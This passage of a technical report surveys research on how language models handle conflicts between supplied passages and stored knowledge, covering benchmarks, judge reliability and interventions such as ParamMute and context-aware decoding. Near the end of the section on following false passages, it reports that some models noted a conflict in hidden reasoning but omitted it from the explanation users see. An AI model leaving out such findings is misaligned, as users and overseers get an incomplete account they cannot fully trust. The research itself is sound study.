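This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of incentives, since training for reasoning typically rewards correct final answers. The evidence from Tülu 3, an open family of models, is more mixed. The models got worse at declining to answer after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, but for questions with underspecified context, the sharpest drop came earlier, when they learned to imitate example responses. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples included few questions with missing context, which would be the same gap that Ahmed and colleagues found in training data for images.

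The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results show that the habit of answering instead of declining can change. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, declined seven times as many of the FACTS memory questions as OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3. In AbstentionBench, a prompt that described when to decline also helped, without causing many needless refusals.

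### Keeping to a document that has the answer

A model can also add outside knowledge when the passage is sufficient. Another part of FACTS, Grounding, tests this with documents of up to 32,000 tokens and requests for long answers, such as summaries. Each prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. Two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fail a response if any claim that needs support lacks it. They also fail vague or evasive responses, because a model could otherwise score well with answers that contain almost no information. The document always contains enough information to fulfill the request, so the test measures unsupported additions, not whether a model declines when it should.

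In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test, the top score was 83.6%, but the judges were different, so the lower 2025 scores don't mean that models got worse.

Higher accuracy on the memory questions did not lead models to keep more closely to the document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory questions but 5 points lower on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 31% of the memory questions correctly but did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro on grounding.

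Small differences between these scores mean little, because the judges are unreliable. On 320 responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched human ratings 76% of the time and GPT-5's 72%. A judge that called every response grounded would have matched them 79% of the time, though it would have caught none of the unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues chose the judges using a measure that weights grounded and ungrounded responses equally, on which the best combination of judge and prompt scored only 65 out of 100.

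## Text-only questions when the passage contradicts what the model learned

A passage can also give an answer that differs from the one the model learned in training, which researchers call a *knowledge conflict*. The experiments below create these conflicts by applying the first section's change test to many questions. Their results seem inconsistent on whether models usually follow the passage or their training, and the researchers disagree about which source a model should follow.

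### Swapping Germany for Taiwan

The standard method comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions paired with a passage containing the answer and kept those whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number. A program then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the same dataset.

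One question was "Who did US fight in world war 1?" In the original passage, the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. In the edited passage, it declared war on Taiwan. A model that relies on the edited passage will answer "Taiwan", and one that relies on memory will answer "Germany".

Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They defined the *memorization ratio* as

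M = p₀ / (p₀ + pₛ),

where p₀ is the share of these questions on which the model still gives the original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute. Suppose a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time. Its ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. Because the ratio ignores the third group, a model can have a low ratio and still often fail to follow the passage.

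The main tests used T5, an early language model from Google, which the researchers trained to answer questions from passages. Versions trained on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. Versions trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. The edits made some passages clumsy, but that explains only some of the models' errors, because people asked to find the answer still picked the substitute 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the correct answer in unedited passages.

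Larger versions of T5 relied more on memory. On questions from the training set and new questions whose answers had appeared there, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion weights).

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Much of what the models remembered was the training questions themselves. In one version, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. A search program had retrieved the training passages, and the trained model also relied more on memory when fewer of those passages contained the answer.

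As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. This cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions and from 9.3% to 0.6% on news questions. It also raised accuracy on unedited news passages by 4.4 points.

### How wrong the passage is and how sure the model is

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou varied the size of the error in the supplied passage. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that gave the answer. In the passages, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, heavily or absurdly. For example, Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

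Each of six models also answered every question without a passage. This let the researchers identify cases where only the model's own answer was right and cases where only the passage was right.

| Model | Follows a wrong passage when its own answer was right (%) | Keeps its own right answer (%) | Follows a right passage when its own answer was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
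| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

In the remaining cases, the model's answer matched neither the passage nor what the model had learned. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true passages equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore accept correct information that contradicts what it learned without accepting every false passage.

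The further a passage's answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. They also switched to the passage's answer less often when they were more confident in their original one. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the original answer, which was available for three of the models. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that probability, switching became 1 to 4.5 percentage points less common, depending on the subject.

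### Passages that defy common sense

ClashEval counts following a false passage as an error. FaithEval, the benchmark by Ming and colleagues, counts it as the correct response, because its prompt tells the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context". The benchmark has three tasks:

- *Unanswerable* (about 2,400 questions): the passage is relevant but lacks the answer, and the model should reply "unknown".
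- *Inconsistent* (about 1,500): two documents give different answers, and the model should reply "conflict".
- *Counterfactual* (about 1,000): the passage supports a false answer to a school science question, for instance that wood is magnetic, and the model should give that answer.

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no passage. When the passage supported a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time, while people found it 95% of the time in a sample. Results on the inconsistent documents depended heavily on who made the model, with the GPT-4 models averaging 89% and Microsoft's Phi-3 models 6%.

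Larger models did better on the unanswerable passages than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, for example, scored 10.3 points higher than the small version. But across all 18 models, neither size nor general ability reliably predicted how well a model did on these passages. Phi-3-medium scored 75.8% on the original passages, close to the best model's 80.1%, but 7.4% on the unanswerable ones.

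When Ming and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reply "conflict" if documents disagreed, its accuracy on ordinary passages fell from 90% to 85%.

### Why some studies find stubborn models and others compliant ones

The models that Longpre and colleagues tested often gave the answer they had learned in training instead of the one in the passage, but later researchers found models that followed almost any passage. Xie, Zhang and colleagues produced both results with the same models in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023). They asked eight models questions without evidence, had each model write an explanation of its answer, and discarded the questions on which it changed its answer after rereading that explanation. They then contradicted the remaining answers in two ways.

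The first method was the old one of swapping names. ChatGPT read that London, "USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and still named Washington, D.C. as the capital. The swap had left the Washington Monument in the sentence, a strong clue to the original answer. In the second method, ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting a false answer. One passage claimed that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of the royal palace. Models that had resisted the swapped names were very receptive to passages like this. But when Xie and colleagues supplied evidence for both answers, the models tended to keep the one they had learned.

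Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, puts the rate of following fluent false passages at about 96% and tries to explain why other studies found so much less. The paper distinguishes three situations:

1. The model sees only a passage and a question. The quality of the passage then matters most.
2. The model has already stated its own answer when it sees the passage. How well it knows the fact then matters most.
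3. The prompt says which source to use. That instruction then matters most.

On this account, fluent passages and passages with swapped names both belong to the first situation, and their results differ because swapping names makes a passage incoherent.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each false passage was a single sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The last two columns cover only 100 of the questions.

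| Model | Sentence alone (%) | After giving its own answer (%) | Told to use only the document (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The instruction had by far the largest effect on most models, although DeepSeek often used the false sentence even when told not to. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 71.0% of the most famous. (The paper's discussion wrongly gives 94.6% as the figure for famous subjects.) Answering first made a difference only when the model did so in an earlier turn. When the same message contained both a reminder of that answer and the false sentence,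 GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time.

The experiment supports the second and third parts of the theory better than the first. As Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, it never compared coherent passages with incoherent ones, so the evidence on that point is still Xie and colleagues' comparison. The bare sentences do offer a hint, because most models accepted them almost every time even though they had no persuasive detail. Like the fluent passages, they contained no leftover clues to the true answer.

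The paper also overstates how well the old results fit. It compares the 96% of answers that followed the passage with a figure of 47% for swapped names, but the 47% is the share of answers taken from memory. Some answers match neither source, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the size of the disagreement. Longpre and colleagues' rates also varied widely with the training data, and T5 was a much older kind of model, so coherence is unlikely to be the only difference.

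Models that followed the false sentence also weren't always discarding a correct answer they had learned. Without that sentence, the five models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly. If a model hasn't learned who directed an obscure film, for example, it has little basis for rejecting a sentence that names the wrong director.

### The same conflict in different tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) varied the task while keeping the conflict the same. They collected facts that a model stated consistently however they phrased the question. One was that boulders thrown up by an impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They paired each fact with a passage that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly (the pull of Mars made the grooves) and one that contradicted it absurdly (aliens made them at a dance party). The model had to copy the relevant sentence,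 answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge, or report both views.

Conflict between the passage and what the model had learned hardly affected copying, but it lowered all six models' scores on the other tasks, including answering from the passage alone. On that task, GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six, scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned.

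This seems inconsistent with the 100% in the fourth column of the table above, where the instruction was much the same. Differences in the materials probably explain most of the gap. Jeripity Venkata's models had to repeat a name from one short sentence, which is close to copying. Sun and colleagues used longer passages, some of them absurd, about facts the model had learned well, and had it write an explanation before choosing an answer. An instruction to use only the passage seems to work almost perfectly when the model can copy the answer, and less well when it has to reason about the passage.

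When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. The 33.7% may exaggerate the fault, because the plausible contradictions came from datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, and the model may sometimes have switched to a defensible one. Jeripity Venkata's prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, which may be why GPT-5.5 resisted contradictions so much better. Sun and colleagues found that stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not the pattern.

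Adding an explanation to the passage helped the models follow it, and repeating the passage to the same length helped about as much.

If the pattern holds for captions, a model should have little trouble reporting that a raincoat is green when the caption says so. It would be more likely to make a mistake when it has to reason from an unusual detail, for example to work out how many shoes a five-legged puma would need.

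### Graders that overrule the answer key

Many of the tests in this report use a language model to grade answers. The grader receives a question, a *reference answer* that it should treat as correct, and the answer to mark. Here too, the model should follow the supplied text over what it learned in training. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with motor oil and chewing gum. The question was whether one can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. When an answer repeated the passage's advice, GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the remedies were dangerous. The remedies are dangerous, but the grader should have compared the answer with the reference.

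Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 13 graders in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced reference answers with false ones and wrote a matching answer for each. For the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an American actor. A grader that follows the reference should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

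On Natural Questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the answers that matched the false reference. It also rejected 91.7% of the original, true answers, as it should have, so it marked most answers of both kinds wrong. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted more of the true answers, about 35%, despite the reference.

The replacements could be absurd, so a grader might fairly suspect a mistake in the answer key. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of the matching answers. But the graders could do the task when the answer key didn't contradict what they had learned. When the replacement was the grader's own mistaken answer to the question, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, which suggests that stored knowledge caused it.

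Telling GPT-4o to judge only by the reference reduced its loss of accuracy from 37.3 to 22.5 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3. On the same test, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted 98.7% of the matching answers. A Qwen model with 30 billion weights accepted 50.6%, while a version trained to reason before answering accepted 98.2%. The problem therefore seems to affect mainly older graders and those without such training, although Lee and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation and note that larger models did no better.

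Those graders remain a risk for tests of caption readers. If a caption and the reference both say that a puma has five legs, a grader like GPT-4o might mark the faithful answer wrong, and the test would penalise the reader for relying on the caption.

### Is it a fault to follow a false passage?

One could object that a model should not repeat falsehoods just because the passage contains them. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, give the example of a user who asks whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. If a search returns a page that repeats this myth, a model that answers "yes" is faithful to the page but wrong. When the researchers inserted such misconceptions, a standard system that answers from retrieved text was right only 15.0% of the time.

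The objection is sound if the user wants to know about knuckles, but not if they want to know what is written on the page, perhaps to correct it. A model needs different evidence to report what a passage contains than to determine what is true.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model is right with probability c when it answers from memory, and passages are right with probability r. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that every wrong answer is equally likely. If the two disagree, the odds that the model is right and the passage wrong, against the reverse, are

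c(1 − r) : r(1 − c).

The model should therefore keep its own answer when c is greater than r, and otherwise take the passage's. If passages are right 80% of the time, a model with 90% confidence in its answer should keep it, because the odds that its answer is right rather than the passage's are 0.18 to 0.08. At 50% confidence, the odds are 0.10 to 0.40, so it should switch. But if the question is what the passage says, the model should answer "Taiwan", regardless of its confidence in "Germany" or how often passages are right.

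ClashEval's results fit the first kind of question, since its models switched less often when they assigned their own answers a higher probability. Wu and colleagues also tried a correction based on a similar comparison, using whichever of the model's answers, with or without the passage, had the higher probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%, and to 75.4% after they adjusted for models generally assigning higher probabilities when given a passage. But their measure of how often it wrongly kept its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

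The objection counts against the original swapped-fact experiment. "Who did US fight in world war 1?" is a question about history, and "Germany" is the right answer. Longpre and colleagues preferred "Taiwan" partly because they wanted models to keep up with changing facts, and a passage may be newer than the training data. That is a good reason to trust passages in general, but not this one. The objection doesn't apply to FaithEval or the passage-only task in *Task Matters*, because their instructions limit the model to the text.

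Users can therefore word a request to specify which answer they want, and models respond to the wording, though imperfectly. In ClashEval, GPT-4 followed the passage more when the prompt demanded strict adherence to it than when the prompt asked for reasonable judgement. Chen and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to use the passage but override it where it conflicted with established facts, and accuracy on a separate set of altered passages rose from 63.0% to 73.5%.

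Many requests don't say whether the model should answer from the passage or from what it learned. The model can then give the passage's answer and point out the conflict, which serves both kinds of user. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five recent models do this. They took questions on psychology, economics and health that all five could answer reliably, and had a language model write a document supporting a wrong answer to each. They also used two existing question sets, one of them FaithEval. The models usually adopted the false answer on every set except FaithEval, probably because its claims are too obviously false. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict.

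Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning, which users often don't see, than in the explanation they gave with the answer, so they sometimes detected the conflict but left it out of the explanation. When Luo and colleagues set more realistic writing tasks based on the false documents, GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high.

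The objection hardly applies to most captions. A caption that mentions a green banana doesn't contradict anything the reader knows, because bananas are only usually yellow. The caption is the reader's only evidence about the picture, and people seldom write "green" about a yellow banana. But a caption that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome conflicts with a fact about a particular thing. If asked where the photograph was taken, a reader should report that the caption gives the location as Rome and add that the tower is in Paris.

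## ParamMute: weakening stored knowledge inside the model (2025)

A strict prompt tells a model to set aside what it learned in training, but that knowledge remains in its weights and can still affect the answer. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken this knowledge directly. They switched off some of the parts of a model that seem to supply stored facts, then trained the model to rely more on the passage it receives.

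### Where copying and recall happen

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, the model Huang and colleagues mainly used, has 32 layers. Each layer works in two steps and adds the result of each to the token's list. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score for every possible next token.

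The first step, *attention*, brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each layer has many *attention heads* that do this in parallel. Some, called *copying heads*, mostly carry earlier tokens forward. If a caption contains the word "green" and the model is about to name a colour, a copying head can raise the score of "green".

The second step, the *feed-forward layer*, works on one position at a time, so it can't look back at the caption. Its output is a sum,

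Σ aⱼ · vⱼ,

where each vⱼ is a list of numbers fixed in training, and aⱼ measures how well the current position matches a pattern that the model also learned in training. Each term of the sum is a *neuron*. A neuron that responds to bananas and colours, for instance, might add something that raises the score of "yellow". Many researchers therefore regard feed-forward layers as the main store of learned facts.

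This division is only approximate. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most feed-forward neurons without changing a model's predictions much, and suggests that attention may hold a lot of knowledge too.

### How copying fails

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, examined the attention heads and feed-forward layers of Llama 2 7B when its responses departed from an accurate passage. For each attention head, they measured how close in meaning the token the model wrote was to the tenth of the passage's tokens that received the most attention. For each feed-forward layer, they measured how much the next-token probabilities changed between just before and just after the layer.

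In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the match with the passage was closer for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers changed the probabilities more when the response was hallucinated. Sun and colleagues conclude that two failures combine. Copying heads sometimes miss the relevant part of the passage, but more often they find it and the model loses the information before writing the answer. The later feed-forward layers also add too much stored knowledge. If the passage described a green banana, attention would make "green" more likely, but later layers would then make "yellow" more likely still.

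The attention measure is partly circular, because an invented word will usually be further in meaning from the passage than a copied one, whichever head is examined. This may be why nearly every head shows the difference. Sun and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. Adding noise to the copying heads, or amplifying the later feed-forward layers, reduced the likelihood of truthful responses more than the same interference elsewhere. This shows that such disturbances can spoil a good answer, but not that most hallucinations start that way.

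They also used the two measures to detect hallucinations. Given one hallucinated and one truthful response from Llama 2 7B, their detector ranked the pair correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best rival method and 50% for chance. When the detector flagged a token, a companion program strengthened the copying heads and weakened the later feed-forward layers. This reduced hallucinations somewhat, based on GPT-4o's comparisons of the responses.

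### How ParamMute chooses and mutes layers

Huang and colleagues first tested what Llama 3 8B had stored by asking it each question five times without a passage. They kept the question if at least three answers agreed. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then compared the majority answer with a passage that contained the correct one, and the stored answer counted as unfaithful if both models judged that it conflicted with the passage. The test set, CoFaithfulQA, contains about 8,200 questions with unfaithful stored answers from six existing datasets. Because the passage is right and the stored answer is wrong, following the passage gives the true answer, unlike in swapped-fact tests.

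For each feed-forward layer, they calculated the share of neurons that were active (those with aⱼ above zero) and compared unfaithful answers with faithful ones. The unfaithful answers had more active neurons in a band of layers roughly 60–85% of the way through the model. Two larger models showed the same pattern. ParamMute picks the eight layers with the biggest difference and multiplies their output by a factor λ:

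λ · Σ aⱼ · vⱼ.

At λ = 1 the model is unchanged, and at λ = 0 the feed-forward layer contributes nothing. The main experiments used λ = 0, so "muting" here means removing a quarter of the model's feed-forward layers while leaving attention intact.

The method of selecting layers is questionable because the model gave both groups of answers without a passage. An answer counted as faithful if it agreed with a passage that the model hadn't seen. The comparison therefore shows how wrong memories differ from right ones, not how answering from memory differs from answering from text. Muting the chosen layers did make the wrong stored answers less likely. For the answers that agreed with the passage, the paper's appendix reports in one place that muting made them more likely and in another that it made them slightly less likely.

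### Training the muted model

Huang and colleagues then trained the muted model on 32,580 questions with passages. Part of this training was ordinary: it raised the probability of the correct answer given the question and passage. The other part added a penalty,

max(0, γ − log p(answer | question, passage) + log p(answer | question)).

The penalty disappears only when the passage makes the correct answer at least e^γ times as likely. During training, γ rises from 1 to 5, which raises the required ratio from about 2.7 to about 148. Since no probability can exceed 1, by the end the model avoids the penalty only if it gives the correct answer a probability below 0.7% without the passage. The training thus encourages the model both to use the passage and to be unable to answer without it.

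### Results on CoFaithfulQA and ConFiQA

The second test, ConFiQA, has 18,000 questions whose passages contain false statements. Many of the questions require several steps of reasoning or have passages that contradict several stored facts. The table shows the published results averaged over the parts of each test. "Passage" is the percentage of responses that gave the passage's answer, and "memory" is the percentage that gave the stored answer.

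| Llama 3 8B | CoFaithfulQA: passage | CoFaithfulQA: memory | ConFiQA: passage | ConFiQA: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.4 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Prompt presenting the passage as "Bob's opinion" | 55.6 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 14.5 |
| COIECD (adjusts scores during writing) | 62.8 | 10.3 | 60.7 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary training on passages | 67.8 | 6.8 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| KAFT (training that includes altered passages) | 69.2 | 6.9 | 71.0 | 9.7 |
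| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 69.8 | 8.6 |

ParamMute gave the fewest answers from memory on both tests. It gained almost 55 points on ConFiQA, but ordinary training on passages gained 52 without muting anything, and KAFT did slightly better than ordinary training. The unchanged model gave neither the passage's answer nor the remembered one to about 59% of the ConFiQA questions, so part of the gain may come from learning the expected form of answer.

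Huang and colleagues tested the two halves of their method separately on CoFaithfulQA. Muting without training gave 68.6% passage answers and 6.3% memory answers, while training without muting gave 69.5% and 7.0%. Either half brings most of the benefit, and adding muting to training lowers the share of memory answers by less than one percentage point. The muting result is more striking because muting changes no weights yet works about as well as training on thousands of examples.

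The choice of layers made a modest difference. With the same training but eight randomly chosen layers muted, the model answered from the passage 67.7% of the time and from memory 7.2% of the time.

ParamMute did not suppress every stored answer. Huang and colleagues read 50 of its wrong answers and found that 11 came from memory, typically dates, counts or names. When they asked the model those 11 questions five times each, it repeated the same wrong answer every time for eight of them.

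### What muting costs

The muted layers do more than store facts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with ordinary training solved 64.1% and ParamMute solved 9.9%. Solving these problems mainly takes reasoning and arithmetic, since the numbers are given, yet Huang and colleagues treat the fall in their tests without passages as a sign that muting suppresses stored knowledge. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the score fell only from 29.2% to 27.9%, but it had little room to fall because random choice among the four options would give 25%.

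Setting λ back to 1 in the trained model restored the GSM8K score to 63.7%, and setting it to 0.5 gave 54.4%. An operator could therefore mute the layers for questions about a document and unmute them for everything else.

That switch helps less when a single question needs both the text and general knowledge, as in the wet pavement example. Muting might weaken the model's ability to make such inferences along with its tendency to guess.

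ParamMute's results also don't show how the model responds when a passage lacks the answer. Every passage in CoFaithfulQA contains the answer, and even the test with distracting passages included the correct passage. The training examples all end in an answer. Ahmed and colleagues found that a little training on such examples nearly eliminated a vision-language model's ability to decline to answer, so ParamMute's training may well have a similar effect.

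### Adjusting the scores as the model writes

*Context-aware decoding*, from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, leaves the model's layers and weights alone. The model runs twice for each token, once with the supplied context and once with only the question. A program then replaces the score s of each candidate with

(1 + α) · s(with context) − α · s(without context),

and converts the new scores to probabilities as usual. The number α sets the strength of the correction.

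Suppose a caption says that a banana is blue, and a user asks what colour it is. With α = 1 and some made-up scores, the calculation is:

| Candidate | With caption | Without caption | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| Blue | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2 × 1.5 + 1.0 = 4.0 |

The caption had made "blue" much more likely, but still less likely than "yellow". The rule puts more weight on the change the caption made, which makes "blue" the more likely answer. If these were the only candidates, the probability of "blue" would rise from 38% to 95%.

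When the passage contained swapped facts, the method raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA 30B, a model from 2023. FLAN-T5 11B improved less, from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Most of the recent models in Jeripity Venkata's study adopted a single false sentence more than 90% of the time, which leaves even less room for improvement.

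### Why the rule does not make a model decline

Suppose the caption reads "A banana on a kitchen table" and gives no colour. If the caption doesn't affect the answer, each candidate has the same score s with and without it, and the rule gives 2s − s = s. Every candidate keeps its place, so "Yellow" stays ahead of "The caption doesn't say". Shi and colleagues note in a footnote that the rule has no effect in this case. That is harmless for their purposes, but a caption reader should decline to answer here, and the formula doesn't check whether the caption contains an answer.

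A caption that prompts a guess is worse. An example is the earlier caption about a man on a motorcycle, paired with the question of what he has on his head. The scores below are invented and, for simplicity, treat each reply as a single candidate, although the method works token by token.

| Reply | With caption | Without caption | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A helmet" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "The caption doesn't say" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

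This reader would decline to answer without the rule, but with it answers "a helmet", because the motorcycle made helmets more likely and the rule amplifies any such change, whether the caption states the answer or merely suggests it. If reading the caption instead makes a model more likely to decline, the rule increases that likelihood further, so it helps only readers that already detect when something is missing.

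Researchers are still revising the method. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to keep it from doing harm when the context is neutral, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes another variant.

### Seven techniques compared

The inventors of most of these methods report favourable results, often on a narrow set of tests. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven techniques on up to nine models. Two use training or a better prompt, and one has the model check its own answer in separate steps. Two remove attention heads, either those that draw on memory or those that draw on the context. The last two, COIECD and ACD, are related to context-aware decoding. The comparison did not include plain context-aware decoding or ParamMute.

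Each model received three kinds of context: one that supported its stored answer or the correct one, one that conflicted with it, and one that was irrelevant. No technique did best on all three kinds. Removing the memory heads helped models follow conflicting contexts but made them worse at ignoring irrelevant ones, while ACD had the opposite effect. On the two more realistic of the three datasets, gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Changing the prompt took little compute and caused no large losses.

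Three of the techniques scored perfectly with conflicting contexts on the third dataset, which consists of simple artificial statements. None did so on the realistic datasets, so success with short, invented contradictions is a poor predictor of performance elsewhere.

With irrelevant contexts, a model earned a point on CUB only if it gave the same answer as it had without any context. This makes sense for a search system, where a useless page shouldn't spoil a good answer from memory, but it rewards the wrong behavior in a caption reader. Many of the irrelevant contexts were paragraphs from the same Wikipedia article as the right one, much like a caption that covers the right scene but omits the detail. A faithful reader should decline to answer in that situation, and would score zero on CUB for doing so. ACD's good results with irrelevant contexts would then count as a fault, since they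 come from returning to the stored answer.

One of CUB's datasets does allow a form of declining. The model judges whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, and it can answer "None" if the evidence is insufficient. Models with *instruction tuning* (training on examples of requests and good responses) tended to do better on this dataset's conflicting contexts, many of which called for "None".

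### Disturbing the use of context alone

If copying and recall rely on different parts of a model, it should be possible to damage one and spare the other. ParamMute tries to damage recall. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, October 2026) damaged copying instead, in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

The list of numbers that represents each token can vary in 4,096 independent directions. Some hardly affect the scores of the next token, and Kuleshova and colleagues call the weakest 5% (205 directions) the *dark space*. In four layers in the second half of the model, they shuffled the dark components so that each token received another token's. They left the first token alone because it has a special role. As a control, they shuffled a set of ordinary directions chosen to do the same harm to the model's general ability to predict text.

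They then checked which of two answers the model assigned a higher probability. For the swapped facts and a similar set, ConflictQA, the figures are the share of questions on which the passage's answer was more probable than the stored one. The other three sets are yes/no questions with no passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan, and their figures are the share on which the correct answer was more probable.

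| Qwen3-8B | Undisturbed | 128 dark directions | 205 dark directions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped facts | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Shuffling 128 dark directions lowered context-following on swapped facts from 0.88 to 0.37 and recall of stored facts by at most 0.01. The yes/no questions are easy and might have hidden some loss of recall, but the control lowered the same scores by 0.14 to 0.17, so the questions can reveal damage. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where shuffling all 205 directions lowered context-following on swapped facts from 0.83 to 0.65.

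The disturbance made the stored answer more likely, but it also raised the probability of an unrelated name, found neither in the passage nor in the model's memory, by almost the same amount. It therefore hadn't strengthened stored knowledge. The model could no longer use the passage and fell back on whatever was plausible. A model can thus give an outside-knowledge answer because it uses the context too weakly, even if its stored knowledge is no stronger than usual. In that case, muting the stored knowledge would not restore the model's ability to copy from the passage.

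Amplifying the dark component made both models follow the context more often, although in Llama the benefit peaked at low amplification and then declined. These results compare the likelihood of two answers and don't show what the models would have written.

Kuleshova and colleagues also built a detector that combines the size of the dark component with ReDeEP's measure of stored knowledge. Like the classifiers in *Mirage Probes*, it uses a model's internal activity. On long answers to search queries, it gave a hallucinated response a higher risk score than a truthful one 71–77% of the time for three models, compared with 63–72% for ReDeEP. A system could use the detector to withhold suspect answers, which neither muting nor context-aware decoding does, but at this accuracy it would also withhold many good ones.

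### How training can strengthen memory

Instruction tuning may contribute to the problem. Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that models' reliance on context rises at first but then falls as this training continues, a pattern they named *Context-Parametric Inversion*. The fall is surprising because the requests used in training often include supplied text, which would be expected to teach models to follow such text more closely.

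*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises their explanation. Many training examples have answers that the model already knows, and learning from these strengthens stored knowledge. For example, if a caption describes a yellow banana, the model can get the colour right from memory, so many such examples can keep reinforcing recall even after the model has learned to take answers from the caption. For this reason, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* adds conflicting passages from ConFiQA to the training data, much as Longpre and colleagues did with swapped facts.

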